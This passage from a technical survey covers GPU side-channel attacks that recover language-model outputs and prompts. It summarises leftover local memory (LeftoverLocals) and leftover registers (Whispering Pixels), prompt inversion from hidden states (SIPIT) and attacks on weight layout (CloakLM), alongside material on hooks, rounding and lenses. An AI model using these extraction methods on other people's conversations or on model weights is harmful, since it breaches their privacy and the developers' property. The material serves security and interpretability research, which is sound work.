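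DMI-Lib can't capture these weights either, because a HookPoint can sit before or after the fused kernel but not inside it. To show attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues switched to ordinary attention, which writes out the attention matrix. In a 17-token prompt about John and Mary, they found a head in layer 2 that links each repeated name to its first occurrence. Switching to ordinary attention works for research on short prompts, but it loses the fused kernel's speed and memory savings.

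If the model has to keep its fused kernel, one can save the queries and keys and calculate the attention weights from them later, as vLLM Hook does. The saved tensors grow only linearly with prompt length, and one can calculate the weights for just the heads of interest.

The alternative is to change the kernel. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes kernels that return summaries of the attention weights, such as the largest weight or the share that falls on the prompt, without writing out the matrix. These summaries were much more accurate than ones calculated from a stored bf16 matrix, because the ordinary method rounds every weight to bf16 before using it. Compared with a 64-bit calculation, the average error in the largest weight was 0.00000015 for the new kernels and 0.0043 for the stored matrix. The stored matrix still ranked the heads almost exactly as the 64-bit calculation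 did, so the difference hardly matters for some purposes. The main drawback of the new kernels is that someone has to choose the statistics in advance.

### When copying changes the output

A hook can change a model's output even if it only copies activations. Fused kernels often keep intermediate results in fp32. A hook between two operations forces the program to store the first operation's result in main memory, usually rounded to bf16, before the second can use it.

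Suppose a fused kernel computes 1.003, multiplies it by 3 and rounds the product, 3.009, to the nearest bf16 number, which is 3.015625. With a hook between the two steps, the program has to store 1.003 as a bf16 number before multiplying. The nearest one is 1, so the final result is 3.

Yu and colleagues tested whether copying activations changes the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM by comparing its outputs bit by bit with and without each hook. In bf16, copying the queries and keys changed the output, but copying the values, the attention output, the MLP tensors or the final logits did not. In fp32, none of the hooks changed anything. Copying the queries and keys likely had an effect in bf16 because Qwen3 normalizes and then rotates them, and a compiler can merge these steps.

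Small differences can grow from layer to layer. GeometricAGI (2026) took Qwen3-0.6B and replaced its implementation of RMSNorm, the operation that rescales a block's input, with a mathematically equivalent one. The hidden states and output probabilities of the two versions diverged.

Queries copied with a hook come from a slightly different computation than the one that runs without it, which matters to someone who wants to explain a particular answer. Running the prompt with and without the hook and comparing the logits bit by bit would show whether the hook had an effect. Comparing only the generated text is a weaker test, because the most likely token often stays the same when its probability changes a little.

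### Different batches, different numbers

Even without hooks, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations between runs, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the two 1s are added first, the total is 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in fp32, where the gaps between numbers are much smaller, but the same thing happens there at 16,777,216.

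The order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on how many requests it is processing. With a large batch, there are enough rows to keep all the multiprocessors busy, and each can calculate whole sums. With a small batch, a kernel may split a sum of 4,096 products into four parts of 1,024, have different multiprocessors calculate them, and add up the results. A user's activations can therefore change with how many other people are using the server.

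The choice of kernel has a similar effect. Fireworks AI, which serves models to customers, explains that a fused kernel may divide a vector among its threads differently from a separate RMSNorm kernel. When it does, it adds up different partial sums and gets a slightly different scale for the whole hidden state. In DeepSeek V3, this fusion affects the attention path in all 61 layers.

These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the program picks when two tokens have nearly equal logits. From then on, the two runs process different texts.

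vLLM has an optional mode that makes results independent of the batch. According to monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, it replaces the matrix multiplications with kernels that always add in the same order, and it has a single worker compute each query's attention. The post is about a test of this mode that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, so it doesn't yet work reliably on all hardware.

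Researchers who compare activations between runs have to allow for small numerical differences. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments that used fp32 throughout, grouped prompts of equal length to avoid padding, and checked results from reused caches against a full forward pass. Someone who reruns a prompt to study an earlier conversation should likewise expect activations that closely match the originals but are not identical byte for byte. Getting the exact numbers behind an answer requires copying them while the model is producing it, or reproducing the same kernels, hardware and batch.

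### Who can install a hook

Installing a hook requires control over the program that runs the model. For open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, anyone with enough GPU memory has that control. DMI-Lib is open source, although ProjectDMX's *DMI* calls it a research preview and lists only Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the GPT-2 family as supported.

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers. Customers send a prompt and get back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Only the developer can use the methods above, unless the host allows outsiders to use them too.

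A host could let customers copy activations without giving them the weights. vLLM Hook works with vLLM's server program, and a customer can specify in a request which layers' queries and keys the server should capture and return with the answer. The customer would still have to trust the host's numbers, because the customer can't recompute them without the weights.

Customers of a hosted open-weight model can download the same weights and recompute the activations. They need the complete token list, including any hidden instructions, and the number format the host used. If the host serves a 4-bit version, for instance, its activations differ from those of the published 16-bit version by far more than rounding in the additions would explain.

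## What leftover data in GPU memory and registers revealed

A hook delivers each tensor with its name and shape. In January 2024, two groups of security researchers published results on what a program can recover without access to the model's software, using only the unlabeled bytes that another program's kernels left on the GPU. Both groups recovered text because they knew which model had produced the bytes.

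### Uncleared local memory

CPUs have long kept one program's data out of another's reach, but GPUs historically lacked such safeguards, as Wang and Oswald (2024) point out in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. This made leftover data on GPUs easier to read.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, examined OpenCL local memory (NVIDIA calls it "shared memory"), which a kernel uses as a workspace for numbers it needs repeatedly. On some GPUs, these numbers stay in place after the kernel ends until something overwrites them, and the next kernel may belong to another user.

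Sorensen and Khlaaf tested GPUs from seven manufacturers by having one program write a known number and another look for it. They found the number on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination devices they tested returned only zeros, although Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Some Arm devices returned nonzero values, but Arm's engineers concluded that these did not come from another program.

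The amount of leftover data depends on the size of the chip. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units (AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's multiprocessors) with 64 KB of local memory each, or 84 × 65,536 = 5,505,024 bytes in total. This matches the roughly 5.5 MB that Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered each time they ran their kernel. They report a total of about 181 MB per query for a model with 7 billion weights running in llama.cpp, a popular program for using models on personal computers. The model had roughly 33 layers, and 33 × 5.5 MB is 181.5 MB, so the total seems to count one reading per layer.

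### From leftover bytes to words

Local memory never contains the whole model, because a kernel that multiplies two large matrices works on small tiles of them. Weights made up about half of the data left after each layer, or about 80 MB over all 33 layers. That is less than 2% of the model, even when it is stored at 5 bits per weight.

Such a small part is useless as a copy of the model, but matching it against public weights can identify which model it came from. Sorensen and Khlaaf treat this matching as straightforward and don't measure how reliable it is.

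Once the observer knows the model, they can download its unembedding matrix, which takes up 128 MB, far more than local memory can hold. To compute the logits, they then need only the final hidden state. The paper gives its size as 4 KB, although models of this type have 4,096 numbers per hidden state, which would take up 16 KB in fp32. Either size fits into the 64 KB of local memory on one compute unit. An efficient kernel keeps the whole vector there because it needs the same numbers for every row of the matrix.

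In this set-up, the final hidden state was easy to recognize among the leftover data. The observer multiplied it by the unembedding, as the model does, and got the logits for the next token. Doing this for every token of the reply produced text close to what the user saw on screen.

The method works without revealing what happens in the 33 layers, but it cannot always identify the token that the program chose. Suppose the logits give "mat" a probability of 88% and "sofa" 12%. If the program picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, the recovered vector still indicates "mat" when the user saw "sofa".

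At the time, llama.cpp's own kernel for this multiplication kept partial sums in local memory, not the complete vector. Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with their own, which they considered closer to standard practice. They write that a more complex calculation would give the same result with the original kernel, but their demonstration used the replacement.

### Errors in the recovered text

Some tokens appeared twice or not at all because the observer's program had run at the wrong moment. Others were junk because the program had treated other data as the final hidden state.

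Some of the recovered tokens were wrong but close. In the published example, the recovered text includes "Facebook" where the model had produced something else, in an answer that also names companies such as Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf attribute such errors to vectors that the observer copied incompletely.

A small example shows why damage to a vector can lead to a related word. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0.2) for "Google", (1, −0.2) for "Facebook" and (−1, 0) for "banana", and the final hidden state is (3, 1). The logits are 3.2, 2.8 and −3. If the observer's copy of the hidden state has −1 as its second coordinate, the logits become 2.8, 3.2 and −3, and the highest-scoring word changes from "Google" to "Facebook". The two companies' vectors are so similar that one wrong coordinate can swap their order, while the logit for "banana" remains much lower.

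Sorensen and Khlaaf say they recovered the model's reply with high precision, but they support this with a side-by-side example rather than a measured error rate. Recovering the exact prompt from complete hidden states requires a different method.

### What remained in the registers

On the day LeftoverLocals was disclosed, *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) reported a similar problem with registers. The tests covered an Apple laptop, an Apple phone, a Samsung phone with a Qualcomm GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 graphics card. All four could start a new program without clearing the registers first.

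When a kernel ends, its last register values remain, and these can include finished results. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, every kind of register value remained readable, including intermediate ones. On the NVIDIA card, Pustelnik and colleagues could read values from only 16 of every 32 threads, and only values that the kernel had also written to main memory. This excluded the running sums of a dot product. Layer outputs could still appear among the readable values, because in their tests PyTorch and tinygrad, a smaller neural network library, ran each layer as a separate kernel that had to write its output to main memory.

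Most of the recovered data was irrelevant because the GPU was also drawing the screen. In a test where one program wrote marked data for another to find, that data made up only about 5% of what the second program read from the NVIDIA card's registers, even with the best settings.

Pustelnik and colleagues ran GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the NVIDIA card and looked for leftover numbers from its first step. GPT-2 has a vector of 768 numbers for each of its 50,257 vocabulary tokens and another for each of its 1,024 possible positions. In the first step, it adds each token's vector to the vector for its position. There are only 50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168 possible results, which anyone with the model file can calculate in advance. To identify a token, the researchers searched for 16 consecutive numbers that all belonged to the same precomputed vector.

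A single number is not enough to identify a vector. The 51 million vectors contain about 39.5 billion numbers, but fp32 has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns, so many numbers occur in several vectors. Suppose "cat" at position 1 gives a vector that begins (0.3, 0.2) and "dog" at position 2 gives one that begins (0.3, 0.7). The number 0.3 fits both, but 0.3 followed by 0.2 fits only "cat". A sequence of 16 numbers is extremely unlikely to match the wrong vector by chance.

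Pustelnik and colleagues report no wrong or missing tokens. Matching took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer, plus eight minutes to build the table for the first 30 positions. The method can recover both the prompt and the reply because the program feeds each generated token back into the model.

The researchers expect the method to work on much larger models, since all language models begin with some kind of embedding, but they tested only GPT-2. Llama models add no position vector at this stage, so a match would identify the token but not its position, and the observer would have to work out the word order another way.

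### What the registers did not give up

The experiment did not decode any of GPT-2's later layers, where a table of all possible vectors would be too large. After attention has mixed the positions, the hidden state of the fifth token depends on all five tokens, so the table would need an entry for each of the 50,257⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token texts. LeftoverLocals avoided this problem by reading the final hidden state, which takes only one multiplication to decode. The two attacks therefore worked at the beginning and end of the network, where the model has a fixed mapping between vectors and tokens.

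In the same study, Pustelnik and colleagues recovered parts of other programs' windows, but as many small tiles in no known order. They had to reassemble the picture with an algorithm for solving jigsaw puzzles. They also could not tell which numbers stood for red, green or blue, because the GPU assigns registers differently from one program to the next, so they reconstructed the picture in shades of gray.

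With a small image-recognition network on the Samsung phone, they recovered 256 consecutive numbers of the 576 output by a filter in the first layer, or 44.4%. Parts of the image were still clearly visible, because that layer's output resembles its input. A human reader could not make sense of an equally large piece of a hidden state from the middle of a language model.

### Fixes and remaining exposure

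Both attacks required the observer to run a program on the same GPU as the model. This was possible on shared Linux servers, even between Docker containers, which are meant to keep programs separate. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought that large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs between customers in a vulnerable way, but they had no conclusive evidence. Pustelnik and colleagues noted that Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software in the cloud, lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU. Web pages were a smaller risk because the browser systems the two groups examined cleared the relevant memory first.

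The table shows how the manufacturers responded. Apart from AMD's, the entries describe the situation in early 2024.

| Manufacturer | Leftover local memory | Leftover registers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | optional protection since May 2024 | same optional protection |
| Apple | fixes in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still affected | problem reproduced, fix in progress |
| Qualcomm | firmware patch for some devices | problem reproduced, fix in progress |
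| Imagination | fix released in December 2023 | outside the study |
| NVIDIA | not affected | problem reproduced, fix in progress |

NVIDIA may have escaped LeftoverLocals because researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs years earlier, as Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest.

Clearing the memory after each kernel can prevent these leaks, but it has to happen before another program's kernel runs. One driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but in a separate job, so another program's kernel could run first. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, AMD's Linux driver clears both local memory and registers between jobs when this kind of isolation is on.

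The mode slows down a GPU that several programs share, and AMD leaves it off by default, so even an up-to-date driver doesn't protect a shared AMD GPU unless an administrator turns the mode on. For the series that includes the RX 7900 XT, AMD lists a Windows driver from June 2025, 17 months after the disclosure. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, gives the same mode as a protection against the register leak.

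Main memory can have the same weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes GPU main memory that is not cleared well enough, so another program might read what remains. The entry does not mention language models, but main memory holds the KV cache and complete hidden states, so leftovers there could contain much more of a conversation than 64 KB of workspace.

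### Hiding the memory layout

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, protects a closed model's weights from someone who reads the GPU's memory from outside the serving software. It explicitly excludes leftover data of the LeftoverLocals kind from its scope.

Jain and colleagues argue that on an ordinary server, such an observer doesn't need the serving software's records of where each tensor is, because the software puts weights into long, continuous stretches of memory in a predictable order. For Llama 3.1 8B, 91.4% of the address ranges they checked were also continuous in physical memory. They copied the memory, treated each continuous stretch as one piece, and tried different orders until the reassembled model gave the right answer to a known prompt. They could reconstruct models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours.

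CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over 2 MB physical pages. The model's program still uses the same virtual addresses, so its calculations don't change. The share of continuous ranges fell to 2.4%, and the same attack did not succeed within eight hours, even on a 64 MB model. The 32 pages of such a model can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. Moving the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the model ran at its normal speed afterwards.

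The test shows that CloakLM stops an attacker who tries one page order after another. An attacker might still find a better way to tell which pages belong together, as Pustelnik and colleagues did with image tiles, although neighboring weights have no visible edges to match. Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt and aim only to make the theft harder.

Scattering the pages would do little to hide an open model, because CloakLM moves each page without rearranging the numbers inside it. A 2 MB page holds 1,048,576 weights in bf16, or 256 complete rows of a matrix with 4,096 columns. Anyone with the published file could search for those numbers in it and identify the tensor and rows they came from.

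## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

The attack on GPT-2's registers identified tokens with a table of starting vectors, a method that can't be extended to the later layers. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from these layers too. SIPIT works out the tokens one after another, using the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

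Nikolaou and colleagues also proved a theorem about the hidden state at the last position alone, and its result is stronger than what the algorithm achieves. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the model as a function that takes a prompt and returns the final hidden state at the prompt's last position. They prove that this function is injective for almost all possible weights, meaning that different prompts within the model's maximum length always give different vectors.

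The theorem is about hidden states, so it still holds when different prompts get the same answer, as they often do. In the earlier example with "mat" and "sofa", the hidden states (3, 1) and (4, 1) are different vectors, but both make "mat" the top prediction. Many readers misunderstood the paper's title. According to an independent commentary with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the theorem.

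The proof considers which weights would give two different prompts the same hidden state. Suppose a model had a single weight, w, and its hidden state was the number w² for one prompt and w + 2 for the other. These are equal only if w is 2 or −1. Training begins with random weights, and if the program draws w from all real numbers between −3 and 3, the probability of getting exactly 2 or −1 is zero.

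A real model computes its hidden states from billions of weights using sums, products, exponentials and similar operations. These operations are all real-analytic, meaning that near every point a power series (a polynomial that may have infinitely many terms) gives their exact value. Any combination of them is also real-analytic, including the squared distance between two hidden states as a function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a few points on a line or a curve in a plane.

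One set of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that the distance isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the final state to the last token's embedding plus a position vector, and make this sum different for the two prompts. If the difference comes only earlier, they set one attention head to focus on the first position where the prompts differ and carry that token's information to the last position. The colliding weights for any pair of prompts therefore have no volume. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the colliding weights for all pairs together also have no volume.

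Training then changes the weights in many small steps of gradient descent, each in a direction that reduces the model's error. A step could cause a collision if it moved a whole range of weights to the same point. For example, if the error is w²/2 and the step size is 1, gradient descent replaces w with w − w = 0, whatever w was before. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a transformer, with step sizes between 0 and 1, a step can distort a region of weights but can't reduce its volume to zero. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps. The proof also covers training on small batches of data, which is how developers train language models.

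Someone can still deliberately build a model with collisions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. The proof also doesn't apply to models with operations that aren't analytic, such as rounding or the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such models may still give every prompt different hidden states, so the commentary's conclusion that they are not injective doesn't follow.

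The theorem gives no minimum distance between hidden states. Two vectors that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place count as different.

### Running SIPIT on three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of "cat", "dog" and "sat", with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its only layer adds to each embedding half the average of all embeddings up to and including that position. Someone enters the prompt "cat sat", and an observer copies the two hidden states, (1.5, 0) at position 0 and (1.5, 1.25) at position 1. The observer has the model and can run it on any text.

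| Candidate | State at position 0 | State at position 1, after "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| "dog" | (0, 1.5) | (0.25, 1.25) |
| "sat" | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.25) |

For position 0, the observer runs the model on each candidate. Only "cat" gives (1.5, 0), so the prompt begins with "cat". For position 1, the observer runs the model on "cat cat", "cat dog" and "cat sat", and only "cat sat" gives (1.5, 1.25).

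Because attention is causal, the observer can identify "cat" without knowing the tokens after it. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, SIPIT needs at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

In practice, SIPIT tries likely tokens first instead of going through the vocabulary in order. It starts with a provisional vector for the unknown token and uses the gradient to change this vector so that the resulting hidden state gets closer to the copied one. It then tries the token whose embedding is nearest to the changed vector. If that token doesn't match, SIPIT rules it out and continues.

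Rounding can make the copied states differ slightly from the observer's. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still finds the right token if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. In the example, the closest candidates at position 1 are 1.25 apart, so an error smaller than 0.625 can't lead to the wrong token.

### Recovery tests

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on an A100 GPU. On GPT-2 Small, they compared it with a version that tries tokens in random order and with HardPrompts, an earlier method that also uses gradients.

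| Model | Prompts | Method | Recovered exactly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | SIPIT | 100% | 28 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | random order | 100% | 3,890 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 of 10 tokens | SIPIT | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 of 10 tokens | SIPIT | 100% | 549 s |

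HardPrompts is a weak competitor because it looks for prompts that have a similar effect, not for the original wording. A better comparison is the random search, which on average has to try half the vocabulary for each token, or about 25,000 candidates. Using gradients, SIPIT tried 0.21% of Llama's vocabulary per token, or about 270 candidates.

Ten of the GPT-2 prompts were random sequences of tokens, and SIPIT recovered those too. It doesn't rely on the text being plausible, so it can recover passwords as well as ordinary sentences. In another test, with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, states from the last layer took only slightly longer to decode than states from the first.

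### Looking for collisions

In separate experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues tested the theorem itself. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer.

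They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, extended each with every vocabulary token in turn, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, this time among 343 billion pairs. The paper gives this figure for both models tested, but it fits only Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give about 13 billion pairs.

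The commentary calls these tests a nice sanity check but not very significant, since the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and nobody can check all prompts. The choice of prompts is a bigger weakness. The prompts in each of the 343 billion pairs differ only in their last token, whose embedding goes directly into the state being compared. Collisions are more likely between long prompts that end the same way and differ in a single earlier token.

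Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. They write that this compression more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but according to their figures, 4-bit weights increased it by only 79% in Llama-3.1-8B and 54% in Mistral-7B. An increase doesn't mean much, because distances also grow when all the vectors get longer.

### A search that notices its own mistakes

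Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small, using the last layer's states at every position. SIPIT checks a real token after each adjustment of the provisional vector, but their program adjusts the vector up to 1,000 times before checking any. It then checks up to 2,000 of the tokens nearest to the vector and, if none matches, takes the nearest.

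This method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of another 200. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement mainly to the larger number of candidates, but the extra adjustments also helped. The rate was about 84% with 2,000 adjustments and the original 2,000 candidates.

On the same 100 prompts, the two versions of the new method recovered 73% and 96%, while the published SIPIT code recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to recover every prompt, so the new method's failures to find the right token don't count against the theorem.

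Most of the method's mistakes involved very common tokens, such as "the", " and", " of" and the comma. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, which in GPT-2 marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words are close together, so a small error in the provisional vector can put it nearest to the wrong one. The method almost always recovered names, numbers and technical terms, which have more distinctive embeddings. A reconstruction with a few errors can therefore still reveal the most sensitive parts of a prompt.

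An observer can also check a recovered prompt without seeing the original, because a wrong token causes a mismatch at later positions. In the "cat sat" example, suppose the observer had chosen "dog" for position 0. The three candidates for position 1 would then give (1.25, 0.25), (0, 1.5) and (1.25, 1.5), none of which matches the copied state, (1.5, 1.25). In GPT-2, the mismatch accumulated by the end of a prompt was about ten billion times larger after a wrong token than in a correct reconstruction.

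These results matter for services that treat hidden states as anonymous. In split inference, for example, a user's device runs part of the model and sends only the activations to a server, which could recover what the user typed if it has the weights. Adding noise to the states might prevent this. But Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that the noise would have to exceed half the gap between candidate states, which could also make the model's answers worse. Słowikowski and Majewski didn't test any defenses.

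Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data protection rules should treat stored hidden states like prompts. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That opinion covered traces of the training data in the weights, but not the activations that a model computes from a user's prompt.

### All positions or only the last

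SIPIT starts at position 0 and needs a copied state for each token it recovers. The leftover GPU memory in the LeftoverLocals attack held only one final hidden state at a time, and none for the beginning of the prompt, so SIPIT could not have started. A complete KV cache is more promising because it covers every position. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked cache as a possible source, but an observer would have to compare keys and values instead of hidden states.

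According to the theorem, the last state alone determines the whole prompt. But an observer who has only that vector can't check the first token separately, because all the tokens affected the vector together. The simplest method would be to try every possible prompt, which for 20 GPT-2 tokens means 10⁹⁴ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

### How many prompts one vector can distinguish

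For long prompts, no algorithm can succeed with the last state alone. The theorem assumes real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a computer stores each coordinate in a fixed number of bits.

A final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B in bf16 has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors. To specify one of the model's 128,256 tokens takes log₂ 128,256, or about 16.97 bits. A vector can therefore distinguish all prompts of n tokens only if

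16.97 × n ≤ 65,536,

which means that n can be at most 3,862. From 3,863 tokens on, there are more prompts than vectors, and some prompts must share one.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses a general formula to estimate how much text one vector can hold. The number of tokens is at most the number of coordinates times the bits per coordinate, divided by log₂ of the vocabulary size.

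Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, and specifying an arbitrary prompt of that length takes about 2.17 million bits. A hidden-state vector has only 65,536 bits, so each possible vector would have to stand for at least 2^2,100,000 different prompts on average. Nearly all of these would be meaningless strings of tokens, and real text is much more predictable. If real text took only 4 bits per token, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 16,000 tokens, still far fewer than the model accepts.

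The calculation shows that collisions must exist among prompts of 3,863 tokens, but it doesn't rule them out among shorter ones.

Kuratov and colleagues also tested how much text a single vector can hold in practice. They put one adjustable vector in front of a text, left Llama-3.1-8B's weights unchanged, and optimized the vector until the model reproduced the text. The model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of books or fan fiction with at least 99% of them correct. With randomly chosen words, where the model can't guess what comes next, the limit was 792 tokens. By their measure, the vector contributed about 4,900 bits to reproducing a book passage, or 7% of the 65,536 available. An ordinary hidden state may hold less, because nobody has optimized it to store a particular text.

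SIPIT still works on long prompts because it has a separate 65,536-bit vector for each position and uses each vector to find a single token, which takes 17 bits to identify.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derived a similar limit for a whole prompt. If every coordinate lies between −r and r and the model can't distinguish values less than ε apart, a model with d coordinates per position can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs of m positions. For example, with r = 1 and ε = 0.5, a coordinate can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so two coordinates allow 5² = 25 different inputs at one position and 5⁶ = 15,625 across three positions. The exponent grows with the length of the prompt, but the last state has a fixed number of bits. For simplicity, Meyer and colleagues assume evenly spaced values, although bf16 values are unevenly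 spaced.

### When different prompts become almost the same vector

Rounding can also erase differences between much shorter prompts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of prompts that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the final hidden states of the two prompts get closer as the prompts get longer.

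For example, suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt of one 0 followed by many 1s, and averages the digits. With 200 ones, the average is 200/201, or about 0.995025. With 201 ones, it is about 0.995050. These real numbers differ, as we would expect from the injectivity theorem, but both round to 0.99609375 in bf16, so no method can tell the two prompts apart from this result alone.

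In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between the final states approached the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. The difference shrank more slowly with varied digits, and commas after every third digit kept the states well apart.

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) point out that Barbero and colleagues' proof relies on an assumption about how the model encodes position in long prompts that doesn't hold in standard applications. The measurements in Gemma don't depend on this assumption, so they still show that the problem can occur in a real model.

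Both papers came out before the injectivity theorem, and neither contradicts it, because the theorem allows the distance between two states to be arbitrarily small. They do show that prompts with long runs of the same digit would make a harder collision test. Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances in GPT-2 level off as prompts get longer, rather than shrinking toward zero, but they measured this on ordinary text and code, where such runs are rare.

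### Information the model has but may not use

Pasten and colleagues proved that, for any chosen limit on the change in a model's output probabilities, replacing a small enough fraction of the prompt's tokens keeps the change within that limit, no matter how long the prompt is, provided that the last token stays the same. The result applies to transformers whose position encodings stay within a fixed range, as they do in most modern language models.

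To test this, they had several models continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then changed randomly chosen digits. All the models predicted the same next token as before in all 100 trials when one digit was changed, and most still did when nine were changed. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect, and those near the beginning had almost none.

Changing a digit near the beginning of a prompt may still slightly change the final hidden state. Suppose the state is (3, 1) for one prompt and (3.001, 1) for another that differs in one early word. An observer with an exact copy of the state can tell which prompt the model received, even though the difference has almost no effect on the answer. With the same unembedding vectors for "mat" and "sofa" as before, the probability of "mat" rises only from 88.08% to 88.09%.

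Nikolaou and colleagues see their theorem as a sound basis for probing, in which researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read a property of the prompt from the hidden states. They argue that if a probe fails, the reason can't be that the information is missing. This is correct, apart from the limits of precision. But the theorem also makes a successful probe less informative. For example, an observer with the states at every position could recover the prompt with SIPIT and work out whether its number of letters is odd or even. A sufficiently powerful probe could do the same, even if the model had never counted the letters.

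SIPIT recovers only the prompt, so it can't reveal intermediate results, such as a word that the model worked out but that wasn't in the prompt. It also can't show whether the model used a particular word from the prompt. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations that carry the word and see whether the answer changes.

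## Reading words from the middle layers

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8", so it is an intermediate result that SIPIT can't recover. Researchers look for such words with a lens, a fixed mapping from a hidden state to a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the hidden state.

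### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed applying the unembedding to hidden states from earlier layers too and named the method the logit lens. Its formula is

softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where h is the hidden state, norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

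*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle of the network, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens works less well further from the output, because the layers change how the residual stream represents information and the unembedding fits only the representation at the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known problems: the method favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

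### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for these differences between layers. It changes the hidden state before applying the unembedding:

softmax(W_U norm(M h + b)).

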